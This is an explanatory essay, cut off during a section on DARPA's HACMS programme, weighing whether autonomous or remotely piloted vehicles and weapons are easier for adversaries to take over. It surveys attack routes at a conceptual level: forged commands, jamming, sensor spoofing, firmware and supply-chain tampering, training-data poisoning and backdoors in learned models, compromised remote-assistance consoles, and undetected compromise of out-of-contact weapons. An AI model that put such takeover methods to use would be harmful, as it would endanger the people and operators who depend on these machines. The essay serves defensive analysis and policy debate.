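# Are highly autonomous machines safer or riskier than remotely piloted ones when an adversary tries to take them over?

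## What a takeover is and what changes when the command link goes

Uncrewed vehicles are aircraft, cars, boats and other machines that move with nobody on board driving or flying them. Armed forces use them for surveillance and attack, and civilian operators use small drones for inspection, farming, delivery and emergency work. A distant pilot controls some of them over a radio or satellite link, while others navigate on their own using sensors and software. An adversary has to seize each kind in a different way, and researchers disagree about which is safer.

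Regulators now face this question. In the United States, the proposed Part 108 rule would permit routine drone flights beyond the operator's visual line of sight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version, which was still under federal review on 3 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the think tank CSIS, treats the rule as an early test of whether the country can regulate autonomous systems that share infrastructure with everyone else. The proposal would also put cybersecurity duties on drone operators, data service providers and manufacturers, according to *Hacker No Fly Zone*, a note from the law firm Crowell & Moring.

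### How the two kinds of machine work

A remotely piloted system is a machine whose movements a person directs from a distance, moment to moment. Cameras and position sensors on the machine gather data, and a transmitter sends it to a control station, which may be a room of consoles or a phone. The pilot looks at the screen, decides what to do and moves a control. The station sends the instruction back over the command link, which is the radio, satellite, cellular or cable connection through which a person or control station directs the machine. A computer on board turns the instruction into motor speeds, and the cycle starts again. Because the pilot makes the decisions, nearly everything the pilot knows and orders has to cross that link.

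A highly autonomous system can complete its task using its own sensors and software, without continuous direction. Its sensors typically feed a learned model, a program that learns from training examples instead of following hand-written rules. The model turns raw images into objects and positions, such as a wall ahead or a person walking left. A planner then picks a path that suits the goal, and a controller converts the path into signals for the actuators, the motors, brakes or rudders that move the machine. All of this can happen on board, many times a second.

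Most real systems lie somewhere between the two. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, a government agency, describes drones that steady themselves while a person steers, drones that follow a pre-programmed path, and some that navigate and work with no real-time human input. A robotaxi drives itself but may still get remote assistance, meaning advice or approval from a person elsewhere. Most drones, however autonomous, depend on satellites for position and time.

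When the command link drops, a remotely piloted machine loses its decision-maker and falls back on its lost-link behaviour, the routine its makers programmed for that event, such as hovering, landing or flying home. A highly autonomous machine can carry on with the task. It doesn't need a steady stream of orders, but it may still have a radio and onboard software that would obey an order if one arrived.

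### Stopping, blinding, misleading and commanding

People use "hacked" for several different results. An adversary may stop a machine, for example by draining its battery, so that it crashes, lands or never takes off. An adversary may also blind it, usually by jamming, which means drowning out a signal so that the receiver loses it. Jamming can affect the satellite signal, another sensor or the command link.

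Misleading a machine is harder, and is usually done by spoofing, which means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. The best-known case is faking satellite positions. Nothing on board has to break, because the software works as designed but uses false information. ASSURE's *UAS Cyber Security and Safety Literature Review* (2022), written by an alliance of universities for the FAA, describes an experiment by Drew Davidson and colleagues on a drone that used a downward-facing camera to track its own motion. They projected an image onto the ground and moved it. The drone's software assumed that the ground stays still, so the drone drifted.

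An adversary commands a machine when it carries out the adversary's orders as if they came from its owner. The adversary may send the orders over the command link, issue them from a compromised control station, or use a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

A takeover means making a machine do what the adversary wants, not just stopping or blinding it. The only two ways to do this are to command the machine or to mislead it with false information, and commanding gives more control. A commanded machine can do anything its hardware allows, including sending its video to the attacker. A misled machine can only do what its own software would have done if the false information had been true. Even so, ASSURE judges that spoofed sensors may give an attacker partial or even complete control over a drone's movements, especially where the readings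 feed straight into an autopilot.

Yu, Kolotylo and colleagues (2025), in *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics*, similarly distinguish attacks that listen to or disrupt the connection with the command centre from attacks that change how the drone behaves. They note that both may use the same entry point.

The boundary is not completely sharp, because an attack that only stops or blinds a drone can be the start of a crude takeover. ASSURE points out that an attacker who can choose when a drone crashes can also roughly choose where. Many recent drones also switch to a fail-safe routine when they lose the satellite signal, and an attacker who knows the routine might exploit it.

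Spying is not a takeover, because the machine still does what its owner wants. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) describes a computer virus that recorded the keystrokes of pilots flying American Predator and Reaper drones at Creech Air Force Base in 2011. The virus had, however, infected the cockpits from which the pilots sent their commands, and a takeover could begin there.

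### The ways in

A system's attack surface is every point where an outsider can put data, signals or parts into it. For these machines, six points matter most: the command link, the control station, the sensors, the firmware and its updates, the training data, and the people.

An attacker can jam the command link, cut the operator off, replay old messages or forge new ones. Forged commands are the most serious because they can give an attacker full control. Encryption and authentication (proof of who sent a message) are the main defences against forgery, but they do much less against jamming.

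The control station is an ordinary computer with the usual weaknesses, so anyone who gains remote access to it may also gain control of the drone. Shrestha and colleagues searched ten years of research and found no papers on protecting control-station software.

Sensors are an entry point on every machine because they take in input from the outside world. A learned model adds a further weakness, the adversarial example, which is an input designed to make the model misread it. ASSURE's 2025 follow-up for the FAA, *Illustrate the Need for UAS Cybersecurity Oversight & Risk Management*, concluded that the points where a drone's computing meets the physical world dominate its attack surface, and that general-purpose security frameworks do not specifically identify those points.

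Firmware is the low-level software that runs a device's hardware. An attacker with physical access can replace it, and a remote attacker may be able to if the machine installs updates without checking who made them. An attacker can achieve the same thing earlier through a supply-chain compromise, which means tampering with a part, program or update before it reaches the machine. Remotely piloted and autonomous drones both need firmware.

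Data poisoning means planting examples in a model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security lists it among the risks of drones with AI functions. It doesn't apply to a drone that a pilot flies with a joystick and a plain video feed, because that drone has no learned model.

People remain an entry point at every level of autonomy. A pilot can fall for a phishing message or a false reading on a screen. Without a pilot, people still plan the missions, run the ground station and hold the passwords, and ASSURE notes that attackers can target them even when the drone is fully autonomous.

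### One drone, flown two ways

ASSURE's 2022 review contains the most direct published comparison of the two kinds of machine. The team read nearly 550 articles in detail and catalogued 41 threats. It sorted more than 128 uses of small drones into eight groups by whether the drone flies manually or autonomously, within sight or beyond it, and alone or in a swarm. For each group, it listed attacks that might be especially damaging.

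"Manual" in this scheme means that a human operator sends the commands and the system has no autonomous capability. "Autonomous" means that the drone can complete a mission from take-off to landing using sensed and pre-loaded information, although a person can still override it. The table gives the two lists for a single drone beyond line of sight. Its last column comes from a separate part of the review, which groups attacks by whether they crash a drone or hijack it.

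| Attack | Manual | Autonomous | Usual result, according to ASSURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor spoofing or jamming | Listed | Listed | Spoofing: hijacking. Jamming: crash or loss of control |
| Battery draining | Listed | Listed | Crash or loss of control |
| Force-quitting the control application | Listed | Not listed | Crash or loss of control |
| Network denial (disrupting the link) | Listed | Not listed | Crash or loss of control |
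| Database injection (planting false records) | Not listed | Listed | Crash or loss of control |

The two attacks that drop out work by separating the drone from its pilot, which matters less if the drone can finish without one. Database injection is added because an autonomous drone relies on stored information. Shrestha and colleagues, several of whom worked on the ASSURE review, mention altered flight paths and disabled no-fly zones as possible results. Either would mean misleading the drone rather than just crashing it, so the "crash" label in the table is probably too mild.

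Sensor spoofing is on both lists. In the manual case, the false data goes to the control station and fools the pilot, while in the autonomous case it also goes to the autopilot. The lists for drones within line of sight support this distinction. They include sensor attacks for the autonomous drone but not for a single manual drone, presumably because the pilot can see where it is.

The last column makes the comparison less favourable to autonomy than it first looks. The two attacks that disappear without a command link are ways of losing a drone, while the only clear hijacking method on either list remains. But both lists omit forged commands, which the same review elsewhere treats as a route to hijacking. A drone that doesn't need a pilot could in principle be built to refuse them.

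The lists have other limits. They come from a qualitative sorting of published papers, not from counting the results of attacks on matched pairs of drones, and the team calls its assessment "necessarily preliminary". The team put mixed cases under "autonomous", so that group includes drones with a good deal of human control. Database injection also appears on the lists for manual swarms, so it is not unique to autonomy. Poisoned training data is not among the 41 threats, so the comparison leaves out an entry point that learned models add.

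Of the 41 threats in the catalogue, 15 go through the network link and six through the control station, just over half the total. The catalogue lists each threat once, regardless of how common it is or whether it affects a single drone or a whole product line, so the count doesn't show that removing the pilot would remove half the danger.

### A way of keeping count

A better tally asks five things about each entry point: how often adversaries try it, how often they succeed, how much control success gives them, how many machines it reaches, and how long it goes unnoticed. As a rough rule the harm is the product:

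harm = attempts × success rate × degree of control × machines reached × time unnoticed

An invented example shows why all five are needed. Suppose attackers target a fleet's command links 100 times a year, succeed one time in ten, and each time get full control of one machine for one minute. They control 10 machine-minutes a year. Now suppose that once a decade someone tries to install a tampered update on a fleet of 10,000 machines, also with a one-in-ten chance of success, and that nobody notices for a day. The average is 144,000 machine-minutes a year. But if careful checking of updates cuts the chance of success to one in a million, the average falls to about 1.4, and the command link is again the bigger risk.

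Either attack could hit either kind of machine, so the comparison depends on how autonomy changes each of the five factors at each entry point. Autonomy may well lower one factor while raising another. Multiplying the factors together is a simplification, because they affect each other. An adversary who tries often is more likely to get caught, and one with a single very good method may save it for later.

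The usual aviation method rates risk by likelihood and severity, and Shrestha and colleagues apply it to drones using the FAA's scales, on which "frequent" means at least once in 1,000 operations. Four students each scored every attack from their reading of the papers, talked to faculty and other experts where their scores differed by more than one point, and averaged the results. The FAA accepted the scores, but they are informed judgments rather than measured rates. They are also hard to reconcile with the earlier lists. Force-quitting the control application drops off the list for autonomous drones, yet it is scored as frequent and catastrophic for both autonomous and manual landings.

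No one has all five figures for any of the entry points. Experiments can provide a success rate, though usually for conditions the experimenters chose. A well-investigated incident may show how many machines an attack reached and for how long. The number of attempts is probably the hardest figure to get, because a failed attack often leaves the operator with nothing to report.

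## The case that autonomy is safer: there is no line into the machine

In January 2017 John Krafcik, then chief executive of Waymo, the self-driving car company that grew out of Google, told the Financial Times that his cars would stay offline most of the time to protect them from hackers. "There isn't a continuous line that's able to be hacked," he said (Campbell and Waldmeir, 2017, *Google's Waymo Keeps Self-Driving Cars Offline To Hinder Hackers*). By "autonomous," Krafcik meant that a car had neither a human driver nor a continuous connection to the company's remote computers.

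Waymo could do this because everything the car needed for driving was on board. The car connected briefly to fetch information such as a traffic report, and it could go for long periods with no connection. Campbell and Waldmeir explained that the components of a modern car share a central network, so an intruder who gets in through one of them may be able to reach the brakes. In 2015 hackers reached a Jeep's main functions through its connected radio. Other companies were moving toward more connectivity. BMW considered 5G networks essential because its driverless cars would send data constantly and communicate with other vehicles. Krafcik thought such dependence also made a car less reliable, since it would be in trouble whenever the network failed.

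Later that year, Waymo (2017) made a stronger claim in its public safety report. It said it had isolated steering, braking and other safety-critical parts from outside communication. It also described the computer that decides how the car moves and the onboard 3D maps as "shielded from, and inaccessible from, the vehicle's wireless connections and systems".

Krafcik's point was that keeping the connection closed most of the time reduces the number of attempts attackers can make, which is one of the five factors in the previous section. Isolation reduces another factor, the degree of control that a successful attempt gives, because an attacker who breaks into the cellular connection while it is open still can't get from there to the brakes.

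### Templeton's disconnected car

Brad Templeton has worked out the most detailed version of this view. He is a software architect who once chaired the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and, according to Tom's Hardware, advised Google's self-driving car project. In Robohub's *Will robocars use V2V at all?* (2015), he starts from the observation that a large share of the security breaches caused by software faults happen in programs that accept outside input, especially from anybody who cares to send it. The simplest remedy is to "go deaf" and accept no outside input. A car can't do that completely, so Templeton wants it to start every exchange itself, connect only to computers it has reason to trust, and check their identity with digital signatures.

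Two years later Templeton (2017), in *The "disconnected car" is the right security plan for robocars*, turned this into a design. Inside the car, the driving computer has no two-way connection to the entertainment system or to the passenger's phone, which the designer should assume is already compromised. It may send out a one-way stream of information, such as the car's progress on a map, for other screens to display. To change the destination, a passenger sends a request to the company's servers, which clean it up and pass it on.

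The sensors have a separate network and never exchange digital messages with the outside world. Templeton cites the tyre-pressure sensor as a warning, because it reports to the car by radio and researchers had used that signal to hack into ordinary cars.

The one remaining channel connects the driving computer to the servers at the company's headquarters. It has to run over public mobile networks, so the car checks the signature on every message and discards any that fail. The car doesn't rely on outsiders for identification, not even the internet's ordinary address directory. Even a correctly signed message could be malicious, because someone may have broken into headquarters. Templeton would therefore keep the list of permitted messages short, require strong proof that a new one is valuable before adding it, and write the software to minimize the damage from a malicious message.

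One reader, Shai Machnes, thought this went too far. He argued that if the driving computer accepts only signed messages, it doesn't matter whether they arrive through an untrusted entertainment system. Templeton replied that he had asked what benefit each connection brought, and concluded that a physical gap was better where the answer was "not a lot". They disagreed about how far to trust the software that checks the signatures. A physical gap avoids the risk that this software has an exploitable flaw.

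### No messages from other cars

Machnes and Templeton did agree that cars should not take messages directly from other cars or from roadside equipment such as traffic lights. Many engineers and officials wanted these links, known as V2V (vehicle to vehicle) and V2I (vehicle to infrastructure), because they could warn a car about dangers it can't see.

Templeton's main objection to vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) communication in 2015 was that a compromised car could pass malicious software to every nearby car that had the same flaw, and those cars could pass it on. The messages could also be false, even if no one had hacked a unit. In his example, children stand on an overpass with a V2V unit from a junked car, and the unit reports a stalled vehicle in the lane below.

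He also thought the benefit was small. A self-driving car has to detect its surroundings with its own sensors, so V2V helps only with things they can't detect, such as a car coming round a blind corner. Even if the law had required the radios from around 2019, as the US Department of Transportation then hoped, he expected fewer than a quarter of cars to have them by 2025. Most of the useful information could travel through the companies' servers instead. In 2017 he estimated that few messages need to arrive in under 200 milliseconds, apart from those that coordinate vehicles in a close convoy, and that with some effort a message could travel from one car through two servers to another car in under 100 milliseconds.

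Stacy Janes, then Waymo's head of cybersecurity, took the same position in a Forcepoint podcast interview, *Don't Take Data from Strangers*. Supporters of V2V planned to give every device a digital certificate to prove its identity. Janes compared a certificate to a passport: "Just because you have a passport doesn't make you a good person." A roadside unit with a valid certificate may still be compromised, or someone may have stolen the certificate from another device.

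### Why one fooled car matters less than a fleet

Templeton designed against a foreign intelligence agency that can plant spies on the software team and wants to take over large numbers of cars, either to cause mayhem or to shut them all down during a conflict. He wrote that such an attack might kill millions. Criminals worried him less, because they want money and would mostly disable cars for ransom. A criminal might threaten to crash a moving car unless the passenger paid, but Templeton thought this less likely because police and governments would put extreme effort into finding the culprit.

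The main concern with a hostile state is how many cars it can reach with one attack. Tampering with a sensor requires physical access to the car, and showing a sensor something false affects only the cars there to sense it, so Templeton thinks neither attack scales. He adds that false data is less likely to give the attacker a way into the car's computers, unless it can hijack the sensor's own software, which he wants reviewers to check for. By contrast, an attacker can use a flaw in a remote channel on every car that has that channel.

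Suppose that tampering with one car in person takes an hour. Finding a flaw in the remote channel takes a team 2,000 hours, but after that each car takes almost no time. An attacker who wants one particular car will tamper with it in person. An attacker who wants more than 2,000 cars will look for the flaw, and will also be able to strike them all at once. Closing the remote channel therefore does much more to stop large attacks than to stop an assassin. Templeton accepts that people who fear assassination may need extra precautions, such as approving every software update by hand, though he warns that this could leave them more vulnerable.

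### From no line to a line that carries only advice

By 2026 several companies were running driverless services backed by remote assistance. In February Senator Edward Markey asked seven of them how that assistance worked, and most replies made a version of Krafcik's argument. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote that its system does not allow remote control of steering, brakes or accelerator, and concluded that "neither Aurora's team members nor external actors can remote control a vehicle" on the road. May Mobility replied that its assistants have no access to the controls and that the onboard system must approve anything they suggest. On cybersecurity, Waymo answered that the car is independently in control and can refuse any guidance it deems unsafe.

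These companies claim that the line into the vehicle carries advice, which the vehicle checks against what its own sensors show. Janes had explained the idea with a satellite navigation system that tells a driver to turn right into a river. The driver sees the river and doesn't turn. In the same way, he said, a Waymo car can overrule an instruction from Waymo's own servers. If the check works, an adversary who seizes the company's end of the line gains much less than one who seizes a drone pilot's console, because the drone has no such check on its orders.

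The companies differ in how strictly they apply this. Waymo's letter describes a tool that staff could use to move a stopped car at 2 mph, though it has so far been used only in training. Tesla lets its staff drive a car directly at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

### Weapons that need no radio

The military version of the argument begins with jamming. The defender can put a jammer beside the target, where a remotely piloted drone most needs its link. A drone that can recognise the target and steer itself over the last stretch has no link for the jammer to cut. By the same reasoning, an enemy who captures the control station or learns to forge its orders can't take over a weapon that has stopped accepting orders.

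Jamming has already pushed drones in Ukraine towards autonomy, as Valle (2026) reported in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, an article for the Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad. In June 2026 pilots there were still flying the drones by hand, while neural networks recognised objects and steered the final part of the flight. Valle adds that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily. Until they near the target, the drones therefore still have a command link that an enemy could jam or try to seize.

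The military argument is also mostly about jamming, which is a different danger from Templeton's because jamming alone doesn't give an adversary control. A drone that can finish its mission without its radio is protected against jamming even if the radio stays on, but to be safe from forged orders it has to ignore the radio or have none.

### What the argument needs

The case depends on three premises. The first is that adversaries take machines over mainly through links. If most takeovers came through sensors or firmware instead, removing the link would prevent few of them.

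Templeton's comparison also assumes that attacks on sensors stay local, so that an attacker must do new work for each car or place. The comparison would be weaker if one false signal could mislead many machines at once, or if a trick that fooled one car could be easily reused against every car with the same software.

Finally, makers have to be able to remove the link in practice. The link includes software updates, new maps and remote assistance as well as live steering commands, since all of them bring outside data into the machine. If a maker keeps some of these and relies on the machine to refuse bad instructions, the argument depends on the machine reliably telling which instructions are bad.

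### What its holders concede

Templeton worries most about the one channel he keeps. He expects that someone will compromise the headquarters servers, and he says the messages between headquarters and the car would then be the greatest risk of outside compromise. He also sees a great risk in a malicious software update that cars install automatically, and he thinks some of the people who write the software may turn malicious or be foreign agents. He wrote that, in principle, even the company's chief executive should be unable to compromise a car.

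Templeton would require several independent auditors, ideally living under different governments, to sign each update. Every car would have its own keys, and no master key could change many cars at once. For most updates, at least some of the cars would drive to a depot, so a surprise update of the whole fleet would be physically obvious. He admits that mistakes in this system could leave cars unable to move, and that most security systems block authorised use far too often.

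Janes also said that an attack on the whole fleet is the major concern for everyone in the field, and that Waymo spends a lot of energy protecting against it. Waymo has softened its claim of isolation in at least one place. *On The Road to Fully Self-Driving* (2020), a later edition of its safety report, omits the passage on isolated steering and braking. It says instead that Waymo uses "layers of security" to protect those functions against unauthorised communications, including control commands. An undated Waymo page for the public still describes them as "designed to be isolated", so Waymo may have made its wording more cautious without changing the design.

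In *Waymo Overseas Human Assist Wasn't Secret, But Is It Secure?*, Templeton (2026) wrote of remote assistance that "at some point these consoles will be compromised". He judged the present threat "not large", because an intruder could apparently move a vehicle only very slowly, and most requests only ask the operator to choose among options the car is already considering. But he also listed requests that matter more for safety, in which an operator may tell a car to ignore an obstacle, enter a lane that looks closed, or proceed at what appears to be a red light.

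## The case that autonomy is riskier: no one is there to notice or stop it

If an owner removes a weapon's communications link to keep hackers out, the owner can no longer retake control when the weapon starts to misbehave. Paul Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, wrote that building fully autonomous weapons so that hackers have no link to attack "would be a strange choice". Malware can still get in by other routes, such as a USB stick used during maintenance. An adversary might get in somewhat less often but could do far more damage each time, so Scharre expected the balance of risk to favour keeping a person able to intervene.

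Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, based his argument on how bad the failures of autonomous weapons would be. He assumed that the weapons would work properly and lawfully under most conditions, and allowed that they might fail less often than weapons under human control.

### Damage before anyone intervenes

Scharre's central idea is damage potential, the harm a misbehaving system could do before a person corrects it. It depends on how dangerous the task is, how fast the system works, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long a person takes to step in. That delay varies with the kind of control. A semi-autonomous system ("human in the loop") stops after each task and waits for approval. A supervised system ("human on the loop") carries on unless someone halts it. With a fully autonomous system ("human out of the loop"),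 nobody can watch and intervene in time.

To show the difference, he compares radar-hunting weapons that all have the same hypothetical software fault, which makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has picked, so it has little chance to find a wrong target, and the person can decide not to fire another. The Harpy, a flying munition, searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it has many more chances to find a wrong target, and its owner may be unable to recall the ones already in the air. But each Harpy can hit only one target. A drone with several missiles might stay up for 8 to 24 hours. If a person had to approve each shot, they could stop it after its first mistake. If no approval were needed, it could keep firing until it ran out of missiles.

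This comparison is between a machine that needs a person's approval to fire and one that doesn't. No pilot steers either machine from moment to moment, so the comparison supports giving a person a veto more than it supports remote piloting. The veto also needs a communications link, but Scharre notes that a drone could send an image of the target for approval over a fairly slow connection.

Scharre's main real-world example is the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An operator had approved the first of those shots, so having a person in the loop didn't prevent it. But people soon saw that something was wrong and stopped the batteries, and Scharre thinks a fully autonomous version could have shot down many more. However, nobody had hacked the Patriots, and an intruder trying to stay hidden would be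 harder to notice than a destroyed friendly aircraft.

### Copies share a flaw, and people differ

As with Templeton's cars, an attack that works on one weapon will probably work on every copy. Scharre therefore wants armed forces to add up the damage that all weapons of the same type in use at one time could do. He most fears large numbers of them turning on their own side together.

People are less uniform than autonomous machines. One soldier's mistake can kill many, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment. Soldiers can also refuse an order that makes no sense. If a voice on the radio tells them to attack friendly forces, they may well suspect an enemy trick, and if the target coordinates are those of their own base, they can dismiss them as an error.

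Scharre's best example of such scepticism is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. Petrov judged that a real first strike would involve more than five missiles, and reported a malfunction. He was right, because the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. An automatic system in his place would have done whatever it was programmed to do. A spoofing attack deliberately produces the same kind of false reading.

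### Three routes for an adversary

In war, enemies look for failures and try to trigger them. Scharre describes three ways to do so: hacking, spoofing and what he calls behavioural hacking.

Hacking means breaking into the system and changing what it does. More capable machines need more software, which makes flaws harder to find. Scharre cites error rates as low as 0.1 per 1,000 lines of code after rigorous testing. At that rate, a program with 20 million lines, roughly what the F-35 fighter has, would contain about 2,000 errors. An attacker may need only one usable error, although many of the 2,000 would be useless for an attack.

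In behavioural hacking, an adversary learns how a system reacts and sets up a situation in which that reaction does harm, for example by deliberately triggering a drone's known fail-safe routine. Unlike hacking and spoofing, this may need neither a break-in nor a false signal. Scharre gives the example of the May 2010 crash, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10% in minutes. American prosecutors later charged a London trader with market manipulation using high-speed trading algorithms. Other research points to several causes at once, so it isn't clear how much of the crash the trader caused.

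An enemy can also exploit the habits of human pilots. But pilots can become suspicious after one bad experience, while a program with fixed rules will react the same way until somebody changes it.

### A compromise that nobody sees

In 2017 the chair of the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons asked whether such machines could be made foolproof against hacking. Industry experts' answer appeared to be a clear no, according to Kerstin Vignard (2017) in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. If some attacks will succeed, how long they go unnoticed matters a great deal. Vignard lists several weaknesses that could let an attack go unnoticed for longer, which she considers unique to autonomous weapons or particularly acute in them.

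When a weapon operates out of contact, its operators can't tell whether it is working correctly or someone has compromised it. Zero-day exploits, attacks through flaws the makers don't yet know about, are a particular concern. The Heartbleed bug, a flaw in widely used encryption software, was present on many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years before anyone discovered it. Most of those computers were in far closer contact with their owners than a submarine drone on a long patrol would be.

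The longer a machine stays in the field, the longer an adversary has to find a flaw and use it undetected. Even if the owner learns of the flaw, they may be unable to send a patch, recall the machine or shut it down. This is a drawback of the isolation that Krafcik and Templeton recommend, since a closed channel keeps out repairs as well as attacks.

The hardest weakness to fix may be that good learned systems sometimes behave strangely. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts called "non-human", but it was a creative solution. Operators who get used to such surprises no longer take odd behaviour as a sign that something is wrong. They can't easily check the reasons for it either, since even the designers often can't trace how a neural network reached its output. Even an operator who is watching the machine could therefore mistake tampering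 for a creative solution.

Vignard adds that a successful attack could disable many machines that the adversary never touched. After the attack, the owner might ground every weapon of that type while investigators worked out whether the cause was a malfunction, a human error or an adversary.

These dangers are plausible, but none is backed by a case in which an adversary took over an autonomous weapon unnoticed. The first two weaknesses also come more from being out of contact than from making decisions on board. A robotaxi, for example, is highly autonomous but hardly has them, because it reports to its company all day. Weapons with human operators are not secure either. Vignard cites a 2014 Pentagon review that found significant vulnerabilities in nearly every system it tested.

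### Ships with nobody on the bridge

A ship's crew can check its instruments by looking out of the window. In *Cyber-Risk Assessment for Autonomous Ships* (2018), Kimberly Tam and Kevin Jones examined what happens without a crew. They modelled three projects then planned for 2020: the Yara Birkeland, a battery-powered container ship for short coastal routes in Norway; the Mayflower, a research vessel meant to cross the Atlantic; and a Rolls-Royce project that would begin with a reduced crew. They scored each onboard system on how easily an attacker could exploit it and how much the attacker would gain.

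On a crewed ship, sensor data helps the crew make decisions. An autonomous ship has to decide from that data alone, so a false reading that a sailor might have questioned can cause a wrong turn. This makes the sensors more valuable targets. For example, attackers used to gain little by attacking a ship's radar because the crew had other instruments and their own eyes.

Adding more sensors may not help much. Tam and Jones point out that many sensors share weaknesses and communicate with the same systems, so a few simple attacks might compromise them all. A crew on shore might then lose access to the sensors, or be unable to tell which were still reliable.

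A ship with no crew may also attract more attacks. Activists who don't want to hurt anyone could be more willing to damage it, and competitors might be bolder about sabotage. But terrorists would have no one on board to take hostage.

But the assessment also contains evidence for the other side. A ship without a crew needs fewer of the navigation systems that people use, and Tam and Jones accept that removing them shrinks the attack surface. They say that adding remote control, however, makes successful attacks both more likely and more severe, because an intruder could gain complete control of important operations. This is an argument against the command link, and it supports Templeton's case. Their remedy also mostly concerns links, as they conclude that safe protocols for satellite communication could drastically reduce the risks.

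The scores are judgments about ships that had not yet sailed. Where a project had published nothing about its cyber-defences, Tam and Jones assumed its ship would have the same defences as equivalent ships at the time. They therefore explain how relying only on sensors could raise the risk, but do not measure by how much.

### The argument in 2026

It is harder to say now, as Scharre did in 2016, that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist". Matthew Rosenquist's *Autonomous Weapons Are a Global Threat to Civilians and Require International Cooperation* (2026) relays a New York Times report on a Russian drone that struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 and killed three civilians. Its operators had sent it towards the area, but its onboard AI reportedly chose the target.

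*Hands on the Trigger*, an April 2026 report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), applies Scharre's argument to weapons with learned models. It relies on him so heavily that it hardly counts as independent support. Its main addition is that engineers could trace the fixed rules in older systems such as the Patriot, whereas a learned model is opaque and vulnerable to data poisoning and adversarial examples. ARI also notes that the best reason for autonomy is that the link to the operator may be jammed or broken, which is exactly when no person can step in.

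Yet ARI has little faith in people who merely supervise, arguing that operators under pressure come to trust the machine and approve whatever it suggests. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for defences that can't wait. Five seconds seems very short, given that ARI says an operator can't properly assess and override a recommendation when the whole engagement lasts ten seconds or less. ARI presents five seconds as a bare minimum that doesn't guarantee meaningful oversight.

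UN talks on autonomous weapons have produced no binding rule. They ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and the 128 countries involved agreed to keep talking until 2028, according to Ana-Maria Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. An earlier draft, the CCW GGE LAWS rolling text of December 2025, would have limited how long the weapons operate and how many targets they engage. It also called for a way to deactivate them in good time, a self-disabling mechanism, or both. By October 2026, phrases on human control and protection had dropped out of the draft, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21.

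The December limits would have reduced damage potential in Scharre's sense, whatever made the weapon go wrong. Some of them work without a radio link. For example, a timer can shut a weapon down after an hour, provided that an intruder who controls the software can't access the timer.

### Where the argument could fail

This argument assumes that people notice takeovers. A pilot will probably notice at once if a drone stops obeying, but may not notice if the screen shows a false position. The experiments discussed later test how often operators catch such problems. Stop Killer Robots told the UN talks in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that users' functional understanding of a weapon is a key part of meaningful human control. That understanding also matters for hacking, because operators who don't know how a machine normally behaves are unlikely to spot tampering.

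People must also be able to act in time, through a channel that the adversary doesn't control. Scharre noted that the supervised weapons of his day were on crewed ships, bases and vehicles, where operators had wired connections and could physically disable a weapon that went wrong. A remote supervisor has to work through software, and a single attack might both misdirect the weapon and lock the supervisor out. His argument is therefore weaker for a pilot on another continent than for people close to the machine.

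The last assumption is that shared flaws do more harm in autonomous fleets. Remotely piloted machines also share radios, firmware and control software, and a flaw in any of these could affect thousands of them. An autonomous fleet shares its decision-maker as well. If a shared vision model picks out the wrong target for piloted machines, each pilot has a chance to reject it, but pilots may be unable to do anything about a flaw in the radio that carries their orders.

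## The case that design matters more than the degree of autonomy

Templeton and Scharre disagree about whether a machine should keep a link to a person, but both fear a single point of failure with enough authority to turn a machine, or a whole fleet, against its owner. On a third view, the degree of autonomy matters less than how much any one input, part or person can make the machine do.

An analyst can apply this view by assuming that an adversary fully controls one entry point and nothing else, writing down the worst result, and repeating this for each entry point. If a cheap drone obeys any radio message, an adversary who controls the radio can take over the drone. An adversary can also take over a drone that flies itself by controlling its camera software, if that software has full privileges on the autopilot's computer. The worst results are about equally bad, even though the drones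 differ in autonomy.

The main evidence comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from about 2012 to 2017. Researchers took vehicles that hackers could seize, rebuilt much of the software and had the hackers try again. The rebuilt vehicles were about as autonomous as before, so any difference in the results came from the design.

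### Proving that software is correct

Testing checks a program on some of its possible inputs. Formal verification uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that the program follows its specification (an exact description of what it should do) on every possible input. A routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer trying a billion a second would need more than 580 years to test them all. A proof covers every case at once, as a proof in algebra does.

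In 2017 nobody could verify all the software in a vehicle. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) argued that engineers should verify the parts that everything else depends on. The most important of these was seL4, a microkernel, which is the core of an operating system cut down to the code that must run with full privileges. It has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof has about 480,000 lines. Its makers spent two person-years designing and writing it, 11 more proving it correct, and another nine improving their proof tools.

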